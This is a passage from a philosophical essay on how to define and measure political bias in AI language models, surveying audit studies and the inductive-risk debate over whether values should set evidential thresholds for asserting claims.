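Other researchers define bias without mentioning norms. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a functional view, on which biases are assumptions that let a person or machine choose among conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually true, and without something like it nobody could tell from shading whether a surface bulges outwards or inwards.

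Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, starts from a similarly value-free sense of bias, as a disposition that a model has before it takes in the details of a question. Resnik's first definition compares two probability distributions. P(o) gives the probabilities of a model's outputs when we ignore the input, and P(o|a) gives them for a particular input a. The bias is

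B = 1 / D(P(o|a) ‖ P(o)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The less the input changes the output, the smaller D becomes and the larger the bias.

A set of 100 disputed factual questions can illustrate this measure. Each question has one answer that suits the left and one that suits the right. The left's answer is true for 60 of them and the right's for 40. One model picks the left's answer with 60% probability, whatever the question. Its D is zero and its bias is infinite. A second model gets every question right, so it also picks the left's answer 60% of the time and has the same lean. But its choice depends entirely on the question, so D averages 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options, and its bias is close to the minimum. A third model that gets every question wrong would have the same D as the second. Resnik's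 measure can therefore show whether a model's answers depend on the question, but not whether they are correct.

Resnik says that calling a bias harmful requires a norm. Suppose nurses do, statistically, tend to wear dresses to formal occasions. He argues that it would still be unacceptable, at a party, to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. That assumption could make someone's guesses more accurate, but it would break a norm about how to treat people.

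### Sixty answers to forty

On the same 100 questions, an answerer that gets every question right gives 60 answers that suit the left and 40 that suit the right. It has no defect if the standard is accuracy, but it has a left-wing bias of 20 points if the standard is that each side should get the same number of favourable answers.

Suppose the left's answer is correct on 60 of 100 questions and the right's is correct on the other 40, and a model gets them all right. If a company then trains the model to give each side's answer 50 times, the model has to switch at least ten answers from the left's to the right's, and those ten will be wrong. It can't switch fewer, because each error in the left's favour would require another in the right's favour to keep the totals even.

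Suppose a model gets 10% of the questions on each side wrong, which is 6 of the 60 whose correct answers favour the left and 4 of the 40 whose correct answers favour the right. Its answers then favour the left 58 times (54 correct answers and 4 errors) and the right 42 times. Counting answers makes the model seem to lean left, while counting errors makes it seem unfair to the left, because it rejected six true claims that suit the left and only four that suit the right. Both comparisons use counts from groups of different sizes, and the error rates are equal. A model with five errors on each side looks even-handed, but its error rates are 8.3% for the left and 12.5% for the right, so it rejects true claims that suit the right 1.5 times as often.

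Equal error rates are a better standard than equal totals, but they can still conflict with accuracy. Suppose the model's ten errors come from 20 questions on which it has no useful evidence. The left's answer is true for 12 of them and the right's for 8. If the model guesses at random, its expected errors are 6 and 4, the same 10% on each side as before. If it has learned that the left's answer is usually true on questions like these, it can pick the left's answer all 20 times. It then makes eight errors instead of ten, but all eight are on questions where the right's answer is true, so the error rates are zero on one side and 20% on the other. This second policy is more accurate, and it treats a claim's political side as evidence of its truth, much as the guest at Resnik's party uses a dress. A third policy, answering "I don't know" all 20 times, avoids both the errors and the unfairness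 but is less useful.

The 60 to 40 split depends on the choice of questions. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions are about climate change and their true answers all suit the left, while the other 80 divide evenly. An auditor could replace those 20 with questions on which the evidence mostly suits the right, such as whether rent control reduces the supply of rental housing or whether nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal. The split would become 40 to 60, and the perfect answerer would then lean right, even though its answer to any given question would be the same. A list can also count one dispute many times, since 20 questions about climate change may all depend on whether greenhouse gases warm the planet.

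### Can the truth favour one side?

People who defend a left-leaning chatbot sometimes reply that the truth happens to favour the left. A conservative could make the same argument for a chatbot that leans right. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The questions in the audit are factual, so that an answer can be right or wrong.
2. On most of them, the evidence supports the answer that suits the left.
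3. That majority does not result from how the auditor chose the questions.
4. The model gives those answers because the evidence supports them.

If all four are true, the lean comes from evidence-tracking and isn't political bias by the norm of accuracy.

Many audits fail because they ask questions that aren't purely factual, such as those about the death penalty or the right level of tax. If the questions are factual but the auditor chose them one-sidedly, the results show only that the model was accurate on that list. It is easiest to check whether the model answers *because of* the evidence on questions where the evidence goes against its usual lean. If the evidence supports the left's answer on 60 of 100 questions and the right's on the other 40, a model that always gave the left's answer would get 60 right and 40 wrong.

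The remaining claim is that the evidence mostly supports one side. An auditor can check this question by question, but the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* (2020) gives a general reason to doubt such claims. Joshi lists nine propositions, on subjects including abortion, carbon taxes, immigration, the minimum wage and guns, and argues that they are orthogonal, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. Yet in a survey of 406 Americans, the answers were correlated. For instance, people who thought illegal immigration was a serious problem tended to oppose more gun control. A single factor, roughly left versus right, accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

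If one side is right about nearly all these disputes, the other side must be wrong about nearly all of them, which is worse than guessing. Joshi compares politics with a hard physics quiz given to the general public. The physicists would mostly agree on the right answers, while everyone else's guesses would be scattered and, with two options per question, about half right. In politics there are two groups, each with consistent answers. If one group is right, the other is wrong more often than guessers would be. Joshi calls such a group anti-reliable and doubts that any realistic way of forming beliefs would make people anti-reliable on so many unrelated subjects. *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company* also distinguishes anti-reliability from ignorance and describes anti-reliable people as "incredibly rare".

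This is a good argument against a partisan who thinks that one party is right about everything. If each of nine unrelated disputes were equally likely to go either way, one side would be right about all nine only one time in 256. The argument is much weaker against a 60–40 split. With 100 unrelated questions, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time. If the 100 questions reflect only 20 unrelated disputes, the figure is about 50%. Joshi also accepts that someone who thinks the other side is only slightly anti-reliable has little reason to reconsider.

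### Replies to Joshi

One reply is that one side distrusts experts, and if experts are usually right about policy, that side will be wrong on many unrelated subjects. Joshi answers that conservatives don't distrust experts across the board, since their views on economic policy are often closer to economists' views than the left's are. He adds that both sides misread data to suit their politics. Research groups whose members share the same politics may also be biased. The point about economists looks weaker now than it did in 2020, at least on trade, where many Republicans have come to support tariffs. Parties can change positions, so a claim that one side is usually right would need checking again whenever they do.

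Joshi finds the reply about morality most promising. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that liberals respond mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also respond to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that the last three mislead people on many issues at once, and a conservative could say that liberals overlook them, but neither reply helps with factual questions.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that one side could be right about every disputed question without the other being anti-reliable, meaning wrong more often than right. Liberals and conservatives agree on a vast number of questions, such as whether slavery should be illegal, but people don't list these as political issues because they don't argue about them. A group that is wrong about every current dispute may still be right about most things, so a list of disputed questions is a poor measure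 of each side's overall reliability.

Hedden also offers a model of how two groups could form. Some people think independently, and each has a better than even chance of being right on any question. Others copy all their answers from a randomly chosen opinion leader. With ten questions and a 60% chance of being right on each, an independent thinker gets everything right about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). Every other particular set of answers is less likely, so the independent thinkers cluster around the truth and the followers around their leaders. Finding yourself in a cluster should therefore make you more confident that you are right about everything, because people who are right about everything almost always belong to one.

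That percentage is also why the model gives little support to a large political party's positions. If only six in every thousand independent thinkers get all ten answers right, a party with millions of members who agree on all ten consists mostly of followers. Hedden accepts that the cluster around the truth needn't be large or prominent, and suspects that the model is unrealistic in many ways. Under the model, when two clusters disagree and nothing else distinguishes them, an auditor should have about 50% confidence in each answer. Higher confidence in either one requires further evidence, above all evidence about the question itself.

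Dellsén's *Interthematic Polarization* describes a mechanism that could explain what Joshi finds implausible. If someone is wrong about one subject, the cause is bad reasoning or misleading evidence, and either may affect other subjects too. A person whose news sources are wrong about climate change is more likely to have been misled about vaccines, because the same sources probably cover both. Errors on unrelated subjects are therefore not independent. The 6% figure above holds only if each question is a separate coin toss, and shared sources would make lopsided splits more common. Dellsén's argument doesn't show which side has the worse sources, since each side can apply it to the other.

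Joshi's objection is therefore a reason to doubt claims that one side is always right, but it cannot rule out that one side is right moderately more often on a particular list of factual questions. An auditor has to look at the evidence on each question to find out whether there is such an imbalance and which side it favors.

### When a neutral rule falls unequally

Social media moderation can help test whether unequal results must come from unequal treatment. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter's later suspension rate was 4.4 times as high for accounts that had shared #Trump2020 as for those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and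 content moderation*. But the conservative users had also shared more misinformation. Mosleh and colleagues found similar differences in misinformation sharing in seven other datasets covering 16 countries, whether experts or politically balanced groups of ordinary people had rated the news sites.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts on each side, and 200 on the right and 50 on the left share false stories. If it suspends half of the accounts that share them, it will suspend 100 on the right and 25 on the left, a ratio of four to one, even though it treats both sides alike. To find a double standard, a researcher would have to compare accounts that shared equally bad material and check whether the platform suspended those on one side more often. The study by Mosleh and colleagues shows that unequal suspensions don't prove bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter had none, because a platform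 could punish one side more harshly even when the two sides offend at different rates.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of expert ratings of news sites, because critics could object that the experts lean left. Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) attach corrections to posts, and X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Of the English-language notes that users proposed from January 2023 to June 2024, 60% were on posts by Republicans and 40% were on posts by Democrats. Of the 19,569 notes that met X's condition for publication, 70% were on Republicans' posts, 2.3 times as many as on Democrats'.

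Those counts would be misleading if Republicans had posted more, but Renault and colleagues found in a random sample of posts that Democrats posted more. Notes proposed on Republicans' posts also passed more often, at 10.4% compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts. If the imbalance came only from Democrats flagging their opponents too eagerly, requiring agreement across the divide should have shrunk it, but it grew. The imbalance also varied by topic, with Republicans having written 82% of the corrected posts on health and 64% of those on the economy.

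This is good evidence that one side shared more false posts on one platform over 18 months. A chatbot that applied the same standard to everyone would have corrected more Republican posts from that period. The result doesn't carry over easily to an audit, because audit questions are usually about policy, not what people share online. A party whose supporters spread more false stories about vaccines could still be right about rent control.

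### Reward models trained on facts

A 2024 experiment seemed to connect truthfulness with a left lean inside the models themselves. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues studied reward models, which score possible answers during training so that a chatbot learns to give the kind that scores well. They wanted reward models that had learned only to prefer true statements to false ones, so they trained models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of four datasets, for a total of 12 combinations. The datasets were facts about people and things from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

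The lean was measured on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. The left-leaning statements had a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models, trained on people's preferences between answers, also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, although their training data also differed.

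Fulay and colleagues tested two rival explanations for the lean. The first was that the truthfulness data contained political content. They found such content in only about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The second was that true and left-leaning statements shared superficial features, such as fewer negations. To test this, they trained a simple model that learned only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, so wording may explain the lean there. The simple model showed no clear pattern on the other three sets, and the researchers did not settle on a cause.

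The results by topic count against the idea that a model will move left if it learns to value truth. If knowledge of the facts produced the lean, the lean should be largest where the science is clearest. Adding up the coefficients that Fulay and colleagues report for the truth-trained models gives the left an advantage of about 0.07 reward points on climate change but 0.23 on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. The right had an advantage of 0.15 on the death penalty and 0.03 on taxes. Removing political material, some of it about climate change, may have weakened the climate result, but no scientific fact would favour both labour unions and the death penalty.

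GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in language that sounds more factual, and matching the statements for length would not remove that difference. The experiment showed that training a small model on uncontroversial facts could change how it scored political opinions, for reasons nobody had identified. It didn't show that the higher-scoring opinions were better supported by evidence.

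### Agreeing with a party

A model can agree with a party without supporting it. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample drawn from about 2.5 million prompts. The prompts combined 212 political issues with 3,916 kinds of writing request, such as "write a blog about", both taken from real conversations with chatbots. For 20 of the issues, the study could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. It placed models and voters on a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). On average the models were about 0.3 from the Democrats and 0.8 from the Republicans, and closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

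Röttger and colleagues call this partisan bias but point out that it needn't have a partisan cause. The models may have favoured same-sex marriage because their developers trained them to "encourage fairness and kindness", not because Democrats favour it. The death penalty results give this some support. Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04, while the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. A model that merely imitated Democrats should have been split as well. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the voters' score averages many people's answers, while a model's score averages its own repeated answers. A single Democrat who slightly opposed executions would also say no nearly every time if asked repeatedly.

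A lean can be a defect even if its origin is innocent. If a company promises that its writing assistant will help both parties' supporters equally well, and the assistant writes warmly about one party's causes by default, the company breaks that promise whatever the developers intended. If the company promises only that the assistant won't state falsehoods, the same text may break no promise. Röttger and colleagues also warn that the 20 issues may not represent US politics, so the figure of 17 out of 20 depends on the list, as does the 60 to 40 above.

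The result also depends on the parties that researchers choose for comparison. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a later study, in which Röttger and others used a similar method before the 2026 Swedish election. The team gave six models, including Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, 77 writing tasks on 107 issues, from nationalising schools to cutting taxes. It then compared the resulting texts, just over 148,000, with the parties' campaign positions. The models favoured no single party and were often near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception and differed sharply from the others on migration, crime and gender.

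The Swedish and American studies used different models and different issues, so they don't show that the same model leans left in one country and sits in the centre in the other, though that could easily happen. On a scale for public spending from 0 (the most) to 10 (the least), two American parties might be at 3 and 8, while the main Swedish parties might range from 2 to 6. A model at 4 would then be left of the American midpoint of 5.5 and exactly at the Swedish midpoint. Models can also end up in the centre in different ways. Chalmers University of Technology reports that GPT mostly wrote neutral and balanced texts. A model that took the left's side on half of the issues and the right's on the other half would have the same average, but its users would read very different texts.

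For value questions, an auditor can defend a national midpoint as a rough standard of equal treatment, as long as they state which country's parties define it. The midpoint is not a defensible standard for factual questions. If one party says a tax cut created 100,000 jobs, the other says it created none, and good studies find none, a model that answers 50,000 is wrong even though its answer is midway between the parties.

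## The argument from inductive risk

Even good studies rarely make a factual claim certain, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to state the claim flatly. Philosophers of science have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether that decision depends on moral and political values.

### The value-free ideal

The *value-free ideal* is the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) bases this view on democracy and personal autonomy. Governments and individuals rely on scientific findings. If scientists' moral views shaped those findings, a few experts would be helping to set goals that voters and their representatives should set, and a patient choosing a treatment would be acting partly on a researcher's morals. Another reason for the ideal is the danger of wishful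 thinking, since wanting a drug to work is not evidence that it does.

Defenders of the ideal accept values in some parts of science. A government may fund research on malaria instead of baldness because malaria kills people. An ethics committee may forbid an experiment that would hurt its subjects, and voters may decide what to do with the results. Dressel explains in *Inductive risk* (2022) that the ideal covers only the work that justifies a finding, such as collecting data, choosing a model and assessing a hypothesis. Even there, scientists may prefer a theory that explains more, since that may help them find the truth. But they may not give a study extra weight because it embarrasses a company they dislike.

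We can draw the same line for a chatbot. Under the ideal, a developer may, for moral reasons, put more effort into medical questions than into celebrity gossip. But if its managers oppose minimum wages, it must not for that reason train the model to be more confident that raising them reduces employment.

### Rudner's argument

Defenders of the ideal admit that real scientists often fall short of it. To refute it, a critic has to show that even a perfect scientist would need moral values to judge a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out to do this. Earlier critics had said that scientists choose their topics for moral reasons, or that they are human and can't shed their preferences. Rudner thought these criticisms too weak, because defenders could answer that choosing a topic comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps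 personal preferences out of it. Rudner's own argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one requires a decision that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore, scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

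Rudner's main example is the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient. We would want to be very sure before accepting it, because a mistake could kill people. We would need much less confidence to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

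The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this problem *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Hempel agreed that values help decide when to accept a hypothesis but denied that they can count as evidence for or against it. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, builds on this by separating a direct role for values from an indirect one. In the direct role, a value is treated as evidence, as when a researcher concludes that a drug is safe because a cure would be wonderful. Douglas rejects this as firmly as any defender of the value-free ideal. Values play an indirect role when they affect only how much evidence a researcher asks for, such as when she orders another test because an error could kill people.

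### Deriving the threshold

A little decision theory makes premise 3 exact. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true. An answerer can either state the claim flatly or withhold it, which here includes hedging. Let *A* be the cost of asserting the claim if it is false, and *W* the cost of withholding it if it is true. If the other two outcomes cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- Stating the claim: (1 − *p*) × *A*
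- Withholding it: *p* × *W*

Stating the claim is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pW*. Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *W*), so the answerer should state the claim flatly when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*).

If a wrong assertion and a wrong silence are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong assertion is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.99.

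Suppose two answerers have read the same studies on whether a herbal remedy is safe to take with a common blood-pressure drug. Both put the probability that it is safe at 0.8. One thinks scaring people away from a safe combination is as bad as reassuring them about a harmful one, and the other thinks the false reassurance is nine times as bad as the false alarm.

| *A* : *W* | Threshold | Expected cost of stating | Expected cost of withholding | Answer |
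|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | "It's safe." |
| 9 : 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | "It's probably safe, but check with a pharmacist." |

These two read the evidence the same way and disagree only about how bad the possible mistakes would be, but a listener might think that they disagree about the evidence or that one of them has misread it.

The derivation assumed that correct answers involve no loss, but the formula holds without that assumption. Dressel gives a more general version that assigns a value to each of four outcomes: stating a true claim, stating a false claim, withholding a true claim and withholding a false claim. *A* is then the difference in value between withholding a false claim and stating it, and *W* is the difference in value between stating a true claim and withholding it.

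The formula gives strange results when withholding a claim is the worse mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a mushroom is deadly, and keeping quiet about a deadly mushroom is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. The threshold is then 0.1, so under the formula the answerer should say flatly that the mushroom is deadly, although it probably isn't. An honest answerer would say that it might be deadly and that nobody should eat it. Serious potential harm can justify a warning without justifying the assertion, so the formula is a reasonable guide to flat statements only when the threshold is at least one half.

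### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, attacked the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A scientist can't tell from the hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether a doctor will give the vaccine to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis 98% probable, the doctor needs 99.9% and the vet needs 90%. A scientist who accepts it misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the 98% and let each of them decide.

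The problem is worse for a general scientific law, which people may use in countless decisions with different stakes. Anyone who writes answers for millions of strangers also faces it. An unqualified "yes" to a question about a drug interaction may be good enough for someone writing a short story but not for someone deciding whether to take the pills.

Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis is 98% probable is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 98%, and that this acceptance also needs a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. He also conceded that there was no agreed theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws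 without saying how probable they are.

Douglas later argued that Jeffrey's reply leads to a regress. If scientists only assign a probability to the 98% figure, they need a further probability for that assignment, and so on. Henschen (2021) replies that in practice the series soon ends. Researchers testing a chemical on rats can estimate the probability that it causes cancer, then the probability that their statistical assumptions hold, then the probability that someone misclassified the tissue samples. They can give rough figures or bounds at each step, and Henschen sees no reason they must accept anything at the end. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) lists Henschen among the critics of Rudner's argument.

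I think this answers the regress but not all of Rudner's point, because having a degree of confidence is different from reporting one. People can be 80% confident of rain without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. But a forecaster who publishes "80%" is making a claim that others will act on and that may be badly off. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that someone has to decide how many possible sources of error to check before giving a probability, and how precise to make it. "80%" is more useful than "somewhere between 50% and 95%" but easier to get wrong.

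Henschen also defends the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's proposal for giving advice without choosing a threshold for the listener. Suppose seismologists are 95% sure that no major earthquake will strike a town this week. They could give the all-clear, which means deciding for the residents that 95% is enough. Or they could tell residents to stay at home only if being caught indoors in an earthquake would be less than 19 times as bad as leaving for nothing. (By the formula above, 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95.) Schurz's example is the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, after which an Italian court convicted several experts over reassurances to the public and an appeal court acquitted most of them. Few frightened residents could make much use of this ratio, but the proposal shows that an expert can leave the value judgement to someone else.

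### Hedged claims

Betz defends the ideal in a similar way but doesn't require numerical probabilities, which scientists often can't supply. On Betz's account, the argument from inductive risk depends on scientists having to choose between plain statements, such as "dioxins cause cancer" and "dioxins do not cause cancer". They can instead give a range, say that something is possible or unlikely, or make their conclusion conditional on an assumption they can't confirm. If two models of a chemical's effects are both plausible, scientists can report what follows from each.

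Betz uses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments, as a model. Its guidance on uncertainty lets report authors state findings at several levels of precision. As Betz reads it, authors who can't agree on probabilities should give a range of values without them, and authors who can't agree on a range should give an order of magnitude. They weaken the claim until the evidence establishes it beyond reasonable doubt, which leaves no significant risk of error that would call for a value judgment.

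Douglas replies that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding the doubt is too small to matter is always a moral judgement. Betz regards worries at that level as unreasonable scepticism, like doubting whether the external world exists. Each is right about some cases. We can be sure, without making a moral judgement, that the sea will rise by between zero and 50 metres over the next century. But a range of 0.4 to 0.8 metres could easily be too narrow, and a city that built its sea wall to match could flood if the sea rose further.

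Hedging also makes an answer less informative. Hicks and colleagues argue that aiming to tell people true things pushes an analyst to say more, while aiming to avoid error pushes the analyst to say less. An engineer who says only that a bridge "may or may not be safe" can't be wrong, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to cross it. Betz shows that scientists can hedge a doubtful statement instead of staking their reputation on it. They still have to choose how far to weaken it, and a weaker statement may leave out something the audience needed.

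### Judgements inside the evidence

Jeffrey's and Betz's proposals concern what scientists say at the end of a study. Douglas argues that scientists run inductive risks earlier, when they choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. If so, a carefully hedged conclusion may rest on judgements that its readers never see.

Douglas's example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In a study published in 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats the most toxic dioxin for two years, in daily doses of 1, 10 or 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Each dose group had 50 female rats, and a control group received no dioxin. The researchers examined slides of thin slices of the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results when setting limits for dioxins in the environment.

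Pathologists then re-examined the same slides twice, and the number of livers with tumours changed each time. Robert Squire reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, which releases dioxins when it bleaches pulp. They used new criteria that were supposed to make classification clearer, but they still disagreed. They settled the disputed cases by vote and counted four out of seven as "consensus". They found tumours in 9 of the 50 livers at the middle dose, 1 of the 50 at the lowest dose and 2 in the control group. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules afterwards.

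A pathologist who classifies every doubtful slide as healthy will miss some real tumours and make dioxin look safer than it is, which risks harm to public health. Classifying them all as tumours will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is and risks needless costs for industry. Douglas therefore argues that pathologists have to consider which error would be worse.

The usual remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the pathologists which rats received the chemical. If they then misjudge dosed and undosed rats equally often, the errors roughly cancel out. Douglas supports blinding, but it could not fully work here because the two higher doses also caused liver damage visible under the microscope. Most of the doubtful slides came from those doses, so the pathologists could tell which way a generous or strict reading would move the result.

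The choice of statistical test raises the same issue. In studies like this one, researchers usually count a difference between dosed and undosed animals as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites an estimate from the 1990s that even a two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million.

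Scientists also had to interpret the finding that rats on the lowest dose had no more tumours than the controls. Dioxin might be harmless below some threshold dose. Eight of the nine middle-dose livers with tumours also showed toxic damage, which suggests that the tumours resulted from the damage, and such damage usually has a threshold. Alternatively, the study may have been too small to detect the effect. If the lowest dose gave tumours to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be a 60% chance that none of the 50 rats developed a tumour because of it (0.99 to the 50th power), yet the same rate in a population of millions would be a disaster. Countries that assumed a threshold set acceptable dioxin levels about 100 times as high as those in countries that did not, such as the United States.

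Henschen replies that these early uncertainties all become part of the uncertainty of the final conclusion, where scientists can report them. Pathologists who find 6 clear tumours and 7 doubtful ones among 50 livers can report "between 6 and 13". That would have been better than presenting a four-to-three vote as a consensus. Reporting a range doesn't remove every judgement, because someone still has to decide which slides are doubtful, and a study that reported the full range at every step might reach no useful conclusion. But it makes the remaining judgements smaller and easier to see. The dioxin case is good evidence that data can contain hidden value-laden choices, but weaker evidence that this is unavoidable.

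### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi objected to the premise that the strength of evidence we need depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and a later paper, he argued that this is true of deciding how to act but not of deciding what to believe. Someone may believe that a mushroom is edible and still refuse to eat it, because a mistake would be fatal. That is a reason not to eat the mushroom, but it isn't evidence that the mushroom is poisonous. Levi thought that scientists, as scientists, only have to decide what to believe.

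Scientists still need some standard for belief. Levi held that a person who seeks only the truth can choose a degree of caution without asking who would benefit from the answer. Such a person doesn't hope for a particular result, and suspends judgement when the evidence is too weak. Levi's position is incompatible with Jeffrey's because it allows scientists to accept hypotheses, which Jeffrey says they never do. Henschen argues only that Rudner's supporters haven't refuted either position, without endorsing both.

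Henschen's best example of Levi's view is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists announced in 2012. They required a signal so strong that, if there were no new particle, chance would produce one as strong only about once in 3.5 million tries. The standard was this strict for technical reasons: they were searching across many possible masses, which made a chance signal somewhere more likely, and some of their statistical models were probably slightly wrong. A false discovery would also have sent later research in the wrong direction. None of these reasons depends on a view about justice or public health.

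Henschen then applies the same approach to dioxin. A scientist who wants only the truth would start by assuming that dioxin does not cause cancer and demand strong evidence to the contrary, because a false discovery would mislead later research. The scientist would also classify most doubtful slides as healthy. Critics may say that this implicitly favours industry, but Henschen replies that the same caution works against industry elsewhere. For example, a company that wants to sell an antidepressant must overcome the assumption that the drug's benefits do not outweigh its risks. Henschen adds that failing to find an effect means suspending judgement about dioxin, not declaring it safe.

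This reply is only partly convincing. A general rule of caution is fairer than one that changes with the sponsor. But classifying a doubtful slide as "healthy" lowers the tumour count that regulators see, and nobody reading that count can tell that the pathologist was suspending judgement. Reporting the doubtful slides separately would fit Levi's view better.

Dressel helps to show how much of premise 3 holds. He divides the harm from each mistake into a scientific part, such as misdirected research, and a wider part, such as injury to patients, and gives each part a weight. With invented figures, suppose that wrongly accepting that a drug is free of poison would do 3 units of harm to science and 97 to the public, and that wrongly failing to accept it would do 1 unit to science and 4 to the public. If only the scientific harm counts, the threshold for accepting the claim is 3/4, or 75%. If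 all the harm counts equally, it is 100/105, or about 95%. A scientist could ignore the harm to the public and use 75% without making a logical error. Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist could therefore keep to the value-free ideal, but in some cases shouldn't.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç go further and argue that scientists shouldn't use social values to set these thresholds at all. They point out that everyone in the debate accepts that science is fallible, and that this doesn't mean scientists must use moral values to decide how much evidence is enough. A significance test usually settles only whether two groups in one experiment differ. Scientists accept a larger claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, after many kinds of evidence have ruled out the alternatives. Uygun Tunç and Tunç also expect that scientists who disagree about evidence can eventually agree, whereas disagreements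 about social values may never end, so building those values into findings would make the findings harder to justify.

This account of how a field reaches a settled view over decades is persuasive, but it is less helpful to someone who has to answer soon. A doctor whose patient asks about a new drug can't wait until researchers have ruled out the alternatives, and would be seriously wrong to require a physicist's standard of proof before mentioning a possible side effect. Rudner's premise is too strong as a description of what scientists must do, but much more plausible as a claim about what people ought to do when others will act on their words.

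### When a scientist gives advice

Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, accepts much of this but denies that it supports Rudner's conclusion. Norton's milder complaint is that Rudner exaggerates, because hypotheses about poisoned drugs and planet-destroying bombs are rare. Most scientific claims have no obvious human stakes, and scientists often can't foresee the stakes that do arise. Niels Bohr could hardly have set a higher standard of proof for his 1913 model of the atom on the grounds that physicists would later use quantum theory to build nuclear weapons.

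Norton's more serious complaint is that Rudner uses "scientist" in two senses. In the narrow sense, scientists investigate nature and report how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. In the broader sense, they also hire staff, dispose of chemicals and advise governments, and these activities raise ethical questions. A scientist who accepts in the laboratory that a drug is pure harms nobody by doing so. Harm becomes possible when the scientist endorses the procedure in a manual that manufacturers will follow, and on Norton's view the scientist makes that decision as a member of society.

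Douglas would answer that the two roles are hard to keep apart, because people treat scientists as authorities. When a toxicologist publishes a finding about dioxin, regulators act on it, and the toxicologist knows they will. Douglas limits the argument to errors with foreseeable effects outside science, and accepts that someone studying beams of atoms may have no such effects to consider.

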